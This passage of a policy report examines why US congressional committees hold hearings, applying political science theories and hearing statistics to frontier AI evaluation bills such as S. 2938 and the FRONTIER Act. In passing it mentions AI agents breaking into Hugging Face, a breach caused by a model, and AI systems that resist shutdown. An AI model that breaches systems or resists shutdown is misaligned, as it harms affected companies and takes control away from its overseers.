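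Park also varied the principal's bias. With opposed members and 10 points for each partisan witness, chairs held hearings 73% of the time if the principal was neutral and 25% if the principal shared the chair's preference. The payoffs explain most of the gap. A chair lost 20 points by holding a hearing. With a neutral principal, one neutral witness was worth about 15 points to the chair through better decisions, and choosing a partisan as the other witness added 10. The biased principal would pick the chair's box whatever the witnesses said, so the chair could gain only the 20 points for two partisan witnesses, the same amount the hearing took away.

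A chair whose party already has the votes may therefore see little point in a hearing. Park expects the effects to be at least as large among real politicians, who are more practised at strategy than students. That may be so, but the students had no voters or party leaders to answer to, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size in Congress.

A later extension, *Committee Chair's Majority Partisan Status and Its Effect on Information Transmission* (Park 2019), compares chairs from the floor's majority and minority parties. When only the majority chair would hold a hearing, the purpose is to grandstand. A minority chair has more reason to call a neutral witness, because only new information can change the floor's mind. In Congress, however, the majority party holds every committee chair.

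Position-taking explains almost any hearing, so it is hard to test. It becomes more useful with Park's addition that the rewards depend on how much the public cares about the subject, because it then predicts more hearings when AI is in the news. Hearings used for posturing can still produce information. In *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, Eldes, Fong and Lowande found that members who were less confrontational with witnesses did not draw out more information.

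### Answering a complaint

Committees also spend much of their time on agencies and problems that no pending bill addresses. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways of overseeing agencies. In a "police patrol", a committee inspects an agency's work on its own initiative, whether or not anything is wrong. In a "fire alarm", Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups learn what an agency is doing and complain about it, and members respond to the complaints. Responding to complaints takes less of members' time and lets them help people who know they have been helped. A committee that does few routine inspections may therefore still be supervising the agency.

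A hearing is one way to respond to the alarm. The theory predicts that it will follow a complaint from someone with the means to make it, and that it will address the problem whether or not there is a bill. For AI, the complaint could come from a hacked company, a former employee or a rival developer. Some proposed rules would make such complaints more likely. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require companies to report serious incidents, so lawmakers would hear about more of them without having to look.

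The fire-alarm theory fits AI less well than it fits an ordinary agency. McCubbins and Schwartz wrote about officials to whom Congress had delegated power, but it has delegated none to AI companies, and there may be no agency to overrule or existing law to enforce. Alarms also come from people who have suffered harm or expect to, and the risk that most worries evaluators, a future loss of control, has no victims yet who could complain.

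When a fire alarm sounds, an individual member of Congress decides whether to write a letter, propose an amendment or challenge an agency at a hearing, and that member bears the burden of doing so (Hall and Miler 2008). The fire-alarm theory doesn't explain why any member would take this on. Mayhew's theory helps explain it, since chairs can use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents (MacDonald and McGrath 2016).

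A committee may also hold a hearing to influence the target of the complaint directly. In Cameron and Rosendorff (1993), *A signaling theory of congressional oversight*, a hearing shows an agency that the committee cares enough to write and pass a law overruling it. The agency may then compromise, giving the committee some of what it wanted without the law. A hearing could similarly pressure an AI company to accept outside testing voluntarily, even if the evaluation bill does not advance.

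*Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control* treats the effort of holding a hearing differently than Diermeier and Feddersen's model does. It argues that committees hold more oversight hearings when they disagree with an agency and when hearings are easy to hold. Committees with more staff would therefore hold more hearings, though each one might be weaker evidence of how much the committee cared.

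### Events and the choice of committee

The theories so far mostly assume that members are already paying attention to the subject. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, first published in 1984, examines how a subject gets that attention. Kingdon described three streams that run largely separately: problems that people have noticed, policy proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. A proposal has its best chance when the three come together, a moment he called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so the people who succeed usually have a proposal ready and have been waiting for a problem to attach it to.

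Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are one way that windows open. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defined them as sudden, relatively rare events that are harmful (or a sign of greater harm to come) and that policymakers and the public learn of at about the same time. A breach by an AI agent could qualify, as the incidents of 2026 illustrate, but a slow improvement in models' scores on a hacking test would not, even if it mattered more.

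A committee can change its plans within weeks if enough members want it to. Ban and colleagues found two hearings that mentioned "coronavirus" in 2019, five in January 2020, 39 in February and more than fifty in the first two weeks of March. Lawmakers were not yet expecting the worst. On March 3, Lamar Alexander, who chaired the Senate health committee, said he believed most people in the United States were at low risk. The figures include hearings on other subjects that mentioned the virus in passing, and an epidemic keeps producing news, unlike a single hacking incident.

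Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones also consider which committee takes up a subject. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they argued that policy can stay the same for decades while one friendly set of institutions controls a subject, then change rapidly when critics get the subject heard elsewhere. Nuclear power was one of their main examples. In its early years, a joint committee of Congress that strongly favoured the industry dominated the subject. As opponents drew attention to safety and the environment, other committees began to hold much more critical hearings.

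Supporters of AI evaluation could use a tactic that Baumgartner and Jones call venue shopping. If the committee that received a bill won't hear it, they can ask another committee that also covers AI to hold a hearing on the subject, though the bill would stay with the first committee.

A common criticism of this approach is that people identify focusing events in hindsight, after Congress has reacted to them, and forget the events that led to nothing. Birkland's definition partly avoids this because researchers can apply it on the day of the event, before anyone knows how Congress will respond. He also found that an event matters more if an organised group is ready to use it. Earthquakes had a community of scientists and engineers who pressed for better policy after each disaster, while hurricanes had much less of one. For AI, having a drafted bill and people campaigning for it may therefore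 matter as much as the size of the incident.

### What the theories predict for an evaluation bill

Several theories can explain the same hearing. If a committee questions an AI company's chief executive two weeks after a breach, it may be answering a complaint, following the news or seeking publicity. Timing alone can't distinguish these explanations, so it helps more to ask whether a bill was before the committee, who sponsored it, and who testified.

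The table applies each theory to a bill that would require risk evaluation of frontier models. Position-taking has its own row because it predicts hearings even when there is no such bill.

| Theory | Which committee | Which sponsor | When | What kind of hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-party agenda control | The one that received the bill, if its chair and most of the majority party support it | A majority-party member whose party colleagues agree | Once the majority is united, shortly before a markup | Legislative, with mostly supportive witnesses |
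| Committees as suppliers of expertise | The one that knows most about testing technology, such as House Science or Senate Commerce | A member with relevant knowledge, from either party | Early, while members are unsure how evaluation works and can still change the text | Non-legislative, or on a discussion draft, with independent evaluators |
| Costly signal to the floor | The one that received the bill, even if its members have extreme views | A committee member whose bill is just short of the votes it needs | Before a floor vote, when other members are undecided | Legislative, on this bill alone, with witnesses who could expose its flaws |
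| Response to outside complaint | The one that oversees the agency or industry involved | The member whom the complainants approached, if there is a bill at all | After a complaint from a harmed company, a whistleblower or a rival | Non-legislative, often investigative |
| Focusing events and venue | Any that can plausibly claim the subject, including one that doesn't have the bill | A member who had a bill ready before the event | Within weeks of an incident, before attention fades | Non-legislative on the incident first, then perhaps legislative on the waiting bill |
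| Position-taking | The one whose chair gains most from publicity, often a subcommittee | None needed | When AI is prominent in the news | Non-legislative, with well-known executives or sympathetic critics |

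## Statistical studies of hearings on all subjects

Political scientists have tested parts of these theories using hearing records that go back to 1945. The hearings cover subjects from farming to defence, but none of the studies is about AI. The studies provide more evidence on which committees hold hearings and whom they invite than on which bills get a hearing.

### How many bills get a hearing

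Calculating the share of bills that get a hearing requires a list of every bill. Most hearing datasets are built from hearing records, so they leave out bills that never got one.

A rough estimate of the share of House bills that get a hearing is possible for 2021 and 2022. *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* (Reynolds and Maehr, 2023), a Brookings Institution study, counted 323 House hearings on the work of federal agencies in those two years, or 19% of all House hearings. That implies about 1,400 hearings on other subjects. House members introduced more than 9,000 bills in the same period, so if each of those 1,400 hearings had covered exactly one bill, about one bill in seven would have had a hearing. The true share could be lower or higher, because many hearings concern no bill and others cover several.

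In *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Congress* (2014), Volden and Wiseman recorded how far each public bill introduced by House members from 1973 to 2008 got, from committee action to becoming law. They combined these results into a score for each member, with more weight for important bills and an average of 1. Members of the majority party scored higher than those of the minority, and senior members scored higher than new ones. Subcommittee chairs had a further advantage, and full committee chairs scored several times the average.

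Volden and Wiseman's score counts a hearing and a markup alike as committee action, and it rises with later success on the floor, so it doesn't show how much a chair's position raises the chance of a hearing. The advantage depends on which committee the sponsor leads. Senator Hawley's subcommittee, for example, is not part of the committee that received S. 2938.

Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2023), in *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking*, found that members of both the majority and the minority scored higher on legislative effectiveness when more of their bills' cosponsors came from the other party. But cosponsors may sign a bill because they already expect it to advance, and a cautious bill attracts both cosponsors and a chair willing to hear it. The finding is therefore weak evidence that adding a cosponsor from the other party to an AI bill would get it a hearing.

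### Bills that skip the committee

House leaders sometimes bring bills to the floor without a committee's approval. The House debates most major bills under a special rule, a resolution that sets the terms of debate for one bill. According to the Wilson Center's *Weak Committees Empower the Partisans*, no committee had reported (formally approved and sent to the House) about 9% of the bills with special rules in the Congress of 1993–94. The share reached 28% in the Congress of 2009–10 and 30% in the next one, which had not yet ended when the figure was calculated. Each party controlled the House for part of this rise. A committee may have held a hearing on a bill it didn't report, so these figures don't measure how many bills reached the floor without a hearing.

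In *Bypassing Congressional Committees*, Bendix (2016) studied which committees party leaders exclude from drafting bills. He scored the ideology of each House and Senate committee from 1989 to 2010, using a standard method that places members on a left-right scale based on their recorded votes. Leaders often excluded moderate committees, polarised committees and committees with moderate chairs. Committees that leaned strongly in the majority's direction tended to keep their role in writing bills.

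Bendix's result fits better with the theory that the majority party controls the agenda than with the theory that committees exist to inform the whole chamber. Under the second theory, a moderate committee should be among the most useful, because its members resemble the chamber. However, the result is a correlation, and leaders may have bypassed a committee for reasons specific to a bill. It also concerns drafting rather than hearings, so a moderate committee could hold a hearing on an AI bill and still lose control of the text.

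### Which chairs hold more hearings

*Who Conducts Oversight* (Feinstein, 2018) examines which traits of committee chairs are associated with more hearings. It covers 14 House committees from 2011 to 2015, with one observation per committee per year, or 70 in all. It counts only oversight hearings, not those on referred bills, spending, proposals for new programmes or the President's proposals. The median was 32 hearings per committee per year, but the most common number was zero. The Energy and Commerce Committee held 101 in 2011.

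| Trait of the chair | Change in oversight hearings, other traits held equal |
|---|---|
| One more two-year term in the House | 6.5% more |
| One more bill introduced during the chair's House career | 1.4% more |
| One more of the chair's bills enacted that year | No clear difference |
| One percentage point more of the vote at the last election | About 0.7% fewer |
| Experience as a prosecutor | No clear difference |

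The chairs' seniority ranged from three terms to sixteen, and Feinstein's estimate implies that the longest-serving would hold more than twice as many hearings as the newest. Electoral safety has a smaller effect, with a chair whose vote share was ten points higher holding about 7% fewer hearings. Two passages in the article describe the opposite relationship, but its regression and conclusion both associate safer seats with fewer hearings.

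Feinstein also tested whether oversight replaces lawmaking, and found that chairs who had introduced more bills also held more oversight hearings. Senator Chuck Grassley had offered a reason to expect the opposite, saying of oversight that "You don't need 51 votes to do it." Feinstein's explanation for the result is that an agency takes a hearing more seriously if the chair could plausibly pass a law against the agency. A chair who writes AI bills may therefore also be the one who holds AI hearings that are not about a bill.

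The evidence for these findings is thin. The 70 observations come from only 24 chairs, and the model has no term for the committee itself. Energy and Commerce covers many industries and agencies and would probably hold many hearings under any chair, yet the model treats its total as an effect of the traits of Fred Upton, its only chair in those years. Feinstein's method also assumes that the counts vary little around their expected values. He says this holds, but the counts run from 0 to 101 and his model explains only about a fifth of the variation, so his margins of error are probably too narrow. Every chair was also a Republican serving while the president was a Democrat.

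### What changes when one party holds Congress and the White House

Reynolds and Maehr could compare House oversight under two presidents with the same party in the majority, because Democrats controlled the House from 2019 to 2022 and the presidency changed hands in 2021. They collected hearings from the House's official calendar, along with letters that committees had published, and sorted both by whether they involved oversight of the federal government.

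| House oversight of federal agencies | 2019–2020, Republican president | 2021–2022, Democratic president |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight hearings | 405 | 323 |
| Share of all hearings | 22% | 19% |
| Share of committee letters | 63% | 32% |
| Share of witnesses at these hearings who came from agencies | 43% | 51% |

House committees did less oversight when their own party held the White House, but the number of hearings changed much less than the number of letters. The pandemic complicates the comparison because committees held 45% fewer oversight hearings in 2020 than in 2019 and sent 44% more letters, which distorted both totals for the period that included 2020. Reynolds and Maehr also cite earlier research in which committees with few staff held no more hearings under divided government than under unified government. Democratic chairs will face a Republican president from January 2027, so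 these results suggest that committees will hold more hearings on how agencies handle AI if they have the staff to prepare them.

The study also compared committees' oversight attention with the share of people who had told Gallup a year earlier that an issue was the country's most important problem. In the House, the correlation was 0.43 for 2019, 0.32 for 2020 and 0.35 for 2022, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In the Senate, it was 0.66 for 2022. In 2021, both chambers gave most attention to defence and foreign policy, which few people had named. With only ten policy areas, chance alone can easily produce correlations of 0.3 or 0.4, so the results are weak support for the idea that chairs hold hearings on whatever worries voters.

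House oversight also concentrated on the issues that party leaders were bringing to the floor. That could mean leaders tell chairs what to investigate, but the study notes that its data can't show this. Chairs and leaders of the same party may simply care about the same issues.

### From proposals to problems

*The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity* (Lewallen, Theriault and Jones, 2020) is the largest study of what committees ask about. It covers 21,830 hearings from 1971 to 2010, more than a third of all those held in that period. Using published summaries, it classifies each hearing by purpose: to consider whether a problem needed attention, to review how an existing policy was working, or to judge whether a proposed solution was a good idea. It also records whether the witnesses presented one side or more than one.

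Overall, 44% of hearings examined a proposed solution and 69% included more than one side. The average hearing had 11 witnesses. Over the four decades, the share of hearings on proposed solutions fell significantly in 12 of the 19 subject areas tracked, and the number of witnesses fell in 16.

The share of hearings that examined whether a proposed solution would work fell most steeply in science and technology, the category closest to AI. Only 31% of hearings in that category did so, and the share dropped by about 4 percentage points with each two-year Congress. But the share that heard more than one side rose by about 2 points per Congress, and the number of witnesses did not clearly change.

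These trends rest on few cases. The researchers found 309 science and technology hearings in 20 Congresses, or about 15 per Congress, so reclassifying one would move a typical Congress's figure by more than 6 percentage points. They also counted proposed regulations as solutions, so their percentages are higher than the share of hearings on a bill. They classed a hearing as presenting more than one side if even one witness dissented.

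A hearing on a bill can still fail to examine it. The study describes a 2015 Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on a bill against human trafficking. Four senators and four campaigners testified, all in favour, and none discussed the text in much detail. Democrats noticed a restriction on abortion funding only when the bill was due for debate, and a long fight followed before the Senate passed the bill 99 to 0. Legislators could similarly miss a preemption clause in an AI bill if every witness at the hearing talked about the danger of untested models.

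Lewallen and colleagues caution that fewer hearings on solutions need not be a bad sign, since committees may have decided they need other information. MacDonald (2023) found a related change in the House Energy and Commerce Committee between 1969 and 2018. From the late 1980s, its hearings that were not about a bill focused less on the conduct of agencies and more on policy questions within its jurisdiction. When the committee invites AI developers to discuss testing, it is holding a kind of hearing that has become more common there.

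### Who gets invited

*Hearings on the Hill* uses a dataset of 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. In *How Are Politicians Informed*, Ban, Park and You sorted the witnesses into 18 types by the organisation each represented. Federal agency officials made up 25% of witnesses. State and local governments supplied about 11%, corporations 9%, think tanks and universities 8%, and trade associations 6%.

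One study tested whether chairs want different witnesses once there is a bill by comparing House hearings with and without one attached. It excluded hearings the researchers had classed as oversight or nominations, and controlled for differences between committees, subjects and Congresses. Hearings on a bill had more witnesses and a wider mix of witness types. Trade associations, labour unions and membership groups had larger shares of the seats at these hearings, while agency officials, researchers and corporations had larger shares at hearings without a bill.

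For an AI evaluation bill, this suggests that independent researchers are most likely to be invited before the text is fixed. Developers are also relatively likely to be invited at that stage, which fits less well with the theory that chairs hold such hearings to get neutral expertise. Once a bill is before the committee, a developer may be more likely to be represented by its trade association.

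One study counted words associated with analysis in House hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2016 to check whether different types of witnesses tell Congress different things. Agency officials and researchers used such words most, while private citizens and religious groups used them least. The gap was small, with an official using about 32 more analytical words than a citizen, when the average witness spoke about 1,900 words. Word counts can't show whether the analysis was correct or whether any member followed it.

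When the House majority and the President came from different parties, agency officials' share of witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points. The share from think tanks and universities rose by 2 points, a large change given their average of 9.3%. Staff from Congress's own agencies and other congressional witnesses gained about 1 point. The fall in officials was concentrated in subjects the President had emphasised in State of the Union addresses. If this pattern holds from 2027, Democratic chairs may call fewer officials from the government's own AI testing programmes and more academics, especially if the President makes AI a priority.

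Ban and colleagues also examined the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress on new technology until the new Republican majority ended its funding in 1995. The House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House committee responsible for science had relied on it heavily. The study compared changes in those committees' witnesses with changes in other committees' witnesses over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected all the committees equally.

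After the two committees lost their own experts, the share of their witnesses from think tanks and universities also fell, by at least 24% relative to its earlier average of 7.3%. The authors suggest that staff had depended on the office to help them find suitable scientists and judge competing claims. The result matters here because these committees have the strongest House claims to jurisdiction over a bill on testing AI models. But it is fragile, because only two committees were affected and Republicans cut committee staff in the same year, which could also explain the drop.

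### Hearings as a claim on a subject

A committee can hold a hearing on a subject even if bills on that subject are referred to other committees. *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, 1995) examined every hearing from 1945 to 1986 on drug abuse, nuclear power, pesticides and smoking, and drew on interviews with committee staff. It concluded that ambitious chairs use hearings without a bill to claim future jurisdiction over new issues and to force a reluctant rival committee to act. *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress* (Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert, 1993) traced several issues through the hearing process. It found that particular committees tended to hear one side of an issue, and that new committees often claimed the issue as people came to see it differently.

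This seems to conflict with King, who found that committees gain formal jurisdiction through the referral of bills, but both findings can hold if hearings work indirectly. A chair who holds several hearings on AI systems that resist shutdown gains staff who know the subject and contacts who may write the next bill so that it is referred to the chair's committee. If another committee has been holding an earlier bill, the chair's hearings may also embarrass it into scheduling its own.

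The choice of four subjects limits how widely the conclusion applies. Public attitudes to nuclear power, pesticides and smoking changed greatly in those decades, which gave committees unusual opportunities to approach them from a new angle. The study can show that such claims happen, but not how often a single hearing on a new subject leads to anything.

### Why the comparisons can mislead

Chairs choose which bills to hear, and a bill that gets a hearing probably already had more support, a better-placed sponsor or a more pressing subject than one that doesn't. This selection problem affects nearly every result above.

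Suppose a committee receives 200 bills, 40 of which have broad support. It approves half of those 40 and 5% of the other 160, whether or not they get a hearing. The chair holds hearings on 30 of the bills with broad support and 20 of the others.

| | Bills | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given a hearing | 50 | 16 | 32% |
| Not given a hearing | 150 | 12 | 8% |

Bills with hearings are four times as likely to win approval, even though the hearings had no effect. A researcher who could see which bills had broad support would find the same approval rate with or without a hearing, both among those bills and among the rest. In practice, researchers cannot see much of that support because it is expressed in private conversations between members and staff, and cosponsor counts capture only part of it.

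The same problem affects studies of what causes hearings. Members often seek seats on committees whose work matters to their districts or careers. If a sponsor on the committee gets more hearings than one outside it, the seat may have helped, or the sponsor may have known the subject better and written a better bill. Chairs are also unusually experienced legislators, and would probably have had some of their success in any post.

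Researchers can reduce the problem by following the same member before and after a change of position, or the same bill when its sponsors reintroduce it. The change of majority in January 2027 will allow such a comparison, since members can reintroduce the same AI bills under new chairs. The comparison will be imperfect because news about AI will also have changed and sponsors may drop bills they think have no chance.

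Choosing at random which bills get a hearing would solve the problem, but no one has done this, and it is hard to imagine a chair agreeing to it. The nearest field experiment, Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), studied meetings rather than hearings. A campaigning organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. The request described them, at random, as either local constituents or campaign donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they expected donors.

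The random assignment is convincing evidence that the label caused the difference. But a private meeting takes an hour of one office's time, whereas a hearing takes up time on a committee's calendar and publicly commits its chair. The experiment was also limited to requests from one organisation. It supports the idea that donors find it easier to make their case to members, which might eventually lead to a hearing, but it didn't measure whether any chair scheduled one.

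### Counting AI hearings

These datasets mostly end before Congress began to consider frontier AI bills in 2023, so none of their percentages describes hearings on those bills. Extending them would require classification choices that change the results. For example, if the chief executive of an AI company testified about a breach caused by one of its models, with no bill before the committee, the studies would probably classify the hearing differently from one another.

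| Study | Last year covered | Probable classification |
|---|---|---|
| Lewallen and colleagues | 2010 | A hearing on a problem |
| Feinstein | 2015 | Oversight, since no bill, spending request or nomination is involved |
| Ban and colleagues | 2018 | Legislative, unless its description contains a word such as "impact" or "examination" |
| MacDonald | 2018 | Non-legislative, but not oversight of an agency |
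| Reynolds and Maehr | 2022 | Not oversight, since the target is a company |

The Brookings count depends on keywords and on who testifies. Slides from a Levin Center (2021) panel on oversight databases list "investigate", "accountability" and "transparency" among the keywords. A hearing with such a title counts only if it is aimed at the federal government. The method would therefore miss most hearings in which Congress questions AI developers. The Lugar Center's index avoids this problem by having a separate private-sector category.

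Classifying the witnesses would be just as difficult. Ban and colleagues use a witness's affiliation as a guide to the information the witness provides. Under that method, a nonprofit that tests models would fall into the same category as an environmental campaign group. A professor who advises a developer would count as a researcher, and a former employee who testifies against one could count as a private citizen, the type of witness that used the fewest analytical words. Kokotajlo testified in September 2026 as a critic of the industry, but his knowledge came partly from working at OpenAI. A useful count of AI witnesses would need to record whether each had tested a frontier model and who had paid for the work.

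## What happened to US bills on evaluating frontier models

By December 4, 2026, no hearing had been reported on the text of any major federal bill on evaluating frontier models. The Senate Commerce Committee approved one such bill in 2024, but it never became law.

The table lists the main bills, along with a bill on chatbots and children for comparison, because Hawley and Blumenthal also wrote it. "None reported" means that no such session appears in news coverage, though reporters can miss minor ones. "Unconfirmed" marks details missing from that coverage.

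| Bill | Sponsor | Sponsor on the committee? | Cosponsors | Referral | Hearing on the text | Markup | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley | No | Blumenthal, at introduction | Senate Commerce | None reported | None reported | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte | Yes | Five at introduction, including Trahan | House Energy and Commerce | None reported | None reported | In committee, while Trahan rewrites it |
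| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu | Probably not | Moran | Probably House Homeland Security | None reported | None reported | Pending |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Sanders; Casar | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None reported | None reported | Pending |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Romney | Probably not | Four | Probably Senate Commerce | None reported | None reported | Expired January 2025 |
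| Future of AI Innovation Act (2024) | Cantwell | Yes, as chair | Young and others | Senate Commerce | None reported | Approved, July 2024 | Expired January 2025 |
| *For comparison:* GUARD Act, on chatbots and minors | Hawley | Yes | Blumenthal and others | Senate Judiciary | None reported, but one on the subject | Approved 22–0, April 2026 | Out of committee |

Only two of these bills reached a markup. Both had a sponsor on the committee, and Cantwell was the chair of hers. But Obernolte also sits on the committee that has his bill, and it has not moved, so having a sponsor on the committee isn't enough. The table also shows that a bill can get through committee without a hearing on its text, since no such hearing was reported for either approved bill.

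### The two bills of 2024

Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, wrote the Future of AI Innovation Act to put the U.S. AI Safety Institute into law. The institute was a new AI testing office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and without a law, a later administration could close or reshape it. Many technology companies, large and small, supported the institute. But policy disputes and scheduling conflicts delayed the bill's committee markup several times, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). Cruz, then the ranking member, filed dozens of amendments, enough to take up hours of the other senators' time. One would have replaced the bill's entire text with his own.

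The committee approved the bill that summer, but its sponsors ran out of time to get a final vote, even though the bill had bipartisan support, industry support and the backing of the committee's chair. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that at a hearing the following year, Cantwell counted it among seven bills that had cleared committee and then "kind of got stuck in the lame duck", the period between an election and the start of the new Congress.

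Young led a similar bill, S. 3952, in 2026, with Cantwell as a cosponsor. Republicans held the majority by then, which may be why a Republican took the lead. The bill would write NIST's AI standards centre into law and direct it to develop voluntary tests. Neither bill would require developers to have their models tested, so both are much milder than S. 2938.

Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican who was about to retire, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in December 2024 with senators from both parties. That Congress ended on January 3, 2025, so no chair had a realistic chance to hold a hearing on the bill, and we can't infer from the lack of one whether chairs liked the idea.

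### The Hawley and Blumenthal testing bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the same day. Of all the bills, it comes closest to dealing only with evaluation. It would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program.

A developer's duties would begin early, since covered developers include anyone who takes steps to start a training run above 10²⁶ operations. On request, the developer would have to give the programme the system's code, training data and weights (the numerical values a model learns in training, which anyone would need to copy it). The programme would then run standardised, classified tests. Its testers would have to try to bypass the model's safeguards at least as hard as real attackers are likely to. Where feasible, independent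 outsiders would also assess the model, and some evaluations would be blind. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks and on its safety measures.

The fine of at least $1 million a day would also apply to a developer that withheld information, and the bill sets no maximum. The FRONTIER Act would usually cap fines at $1 million per violation per day. The difference matters to companies that could earn far more than $1 million a day from a new model.

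S. 2938 would ban only release outside the developer's custody, so a company could keep using an untested model internally while paying the fines. The ban would not have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but the duty to share information would have.

Within 360 days the Secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight, based on the test results, and update the plan every year. The plan would cover certification, licensing and the monitoring of computing hardware. The programme would also propose ways to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

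Critics read the bill as stricter than it is. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, described it that week as requiring the Energy Department's approval, much as Nextgov did, though the text has no such requirement. Had there been a hearing, a senator could have cleared this up by asking the sponsors whether a model that failed every test could still go on sale.

No hearing followed. Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal sits on the Senate Commerce Committee, and its chair, Ted Cruz, had his own ideas about AI law. In a statement about one markup, the committee's *Cruz: Democrats Block Bipartisan Committee Initiatives*, Cruz said that every bill on the list was bipartisan and that 23 of the committee's 28 members had cosponsored at least one of them, adding, "That's by design." S. 2938 is also bipartisan, but no Commerce member had signed it at introduction, so nobody on the committee had a stake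 in getting it onto such a list. This evidence is only suggestive, because the markup had nothing to do with frontier AI and any list of popular bills will include many written by the committee's own members.

In September 2026, almost a year after introducing the bill, the sponsors bypassed the committee and asked congressional leaders for a vote rather than a hearing. In their letter, which Solender reported, they cited the summer's break-ins by "rogue AI agent swarms" and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." They wrote at a favorable moment, in the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had gone public with fears about their companies' products, but it was too late in the year. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. Senate leaders had little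 reason to give floor time to a bill that the House would not take up, and President Trump was publicly dismissing fears of AI as a hoax.

### The same senators' bill on chatbots

By contrast, the Judiciary Committee, on which both men sit, approved their chatbot bill, the GUARD Act, 22–0 on April 30, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Ban on kids’ companion chatbots advanced by Senate committee* (2026). The bill would ban AI companions (chatbots that simulate a friend or partner) for minors and require companion providers to check users' ages. It would also make it a crime to knowingly provide a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit behaviour or coerces them to die by suicide.

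In September 2025 the Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, which Hawley chairs, held a hearing on the harm of AI chatbots. Parents told the senators that chatbots had driven their children to self-harm or suicide, according to Roll Call. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act the following month. Because the hearing came before the bill, the GUARD Act never had a legislative hearing under the narrow definition. Under the Congressional Research Service's wider definition, the September hearing would count if its purpose was to gather material for a bill.

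Some of the same parents attended the markup seven months later, where the committee softened the bill. One amendment limited the age checks to companion chatbots, so they would no longer cover general-purpose models, and dropped a requirement that chatbots repeat a disclosure every 30 minutes during a conversation.

Cruz also sits on Judiciary, and he voted yes. Two days earlier, he and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had introduced a rival bill, the CHATBOT Act. It would require "family accounts" through which parents could control how their children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that Cruz said he would hold a markup of the bill within a month. So Cruz, who as chair had not acted on S. 2938 for seven months, was willing to vote for a Hawley bill on AI and quickly promised committee time to his own.

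The two bills are about as close to a controlled comparison as the record of AI bills offers, because the same senators introduced them about a month apart, in the same Congress and with the same party balance. One bill went to a committee where Hawley could call the first hearing and both sponsors could bargain over amendments, while the other went to a committee where they could do neither. This supports the idea that a sponsor's committee seat matters a good deal.

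However, the difference between the subjects could explain the result even if the committee had no influence on it. The parents could describe a specific child and a specific product, while nobody could yet testify to having lost a child because the government had not tested a frontier model. A vote against protecting children is also harder to defend to constituents than a vote against an Energy Department testing programme.

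Industry opposition doesn't explain much by itself, because the technology industry also opposed the GUARD Act, the chatbot bill. But a developer could comply with the GUARD Act by keeping minors away from one kind of product, and after the amendment the largest general-purpose models were exempt from the age checks. S. 2938, by contrast, would require every frontier developer to hand over its most valuable secrets on request.

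The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about AI, according to the Associated Press. The list covers the purpose of the GUARD Act, which is to protect children from chatbots, but not the testing of frontier models. A Republican on the Judiciary Committee could therefore vote for the GUARD Act without departing from the President's agenda.

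The choice of committee also depended on the bill's subject. A bill that creates crimes naturally goes to Judiciary, and one that puts duties on companies in interstate commerce goes to Commerce. Hawley and Blumenthal might have done better with a draft that gave the testing to the Department of Homeland Security, since both also sit on the Senate committee that oversees it, though the duties on developers might still have sent the bill to Commerce. They may also have wanted to keep the testing at the Energy Department because of its experience with classified work on nuclear weapons.

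### How the Great American AI Act became many bills

In the House, Obernolte and Trahan divided their proposal to try to avoid the problem of a single unfriendly committee. They started with the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft published on June 4, 2026, that would have frozen certain state AI laws for three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Five days after its publication, Trahan told reporters that "something needs to happen this year" (Bloomberg Government, *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says*, 2026).

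Besides frontier models, the draft covered federal research funding, cybersecurity, classroom curriculum, teacher training, workforce programmes and international standards. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists its frontier rules as covering transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification. The two members split the draft by subject, so that each part went to the committee responsible for it. If they had filed it as one bill, the Speaker could have referred it to as many as eight committees, and any of them could have held it up.

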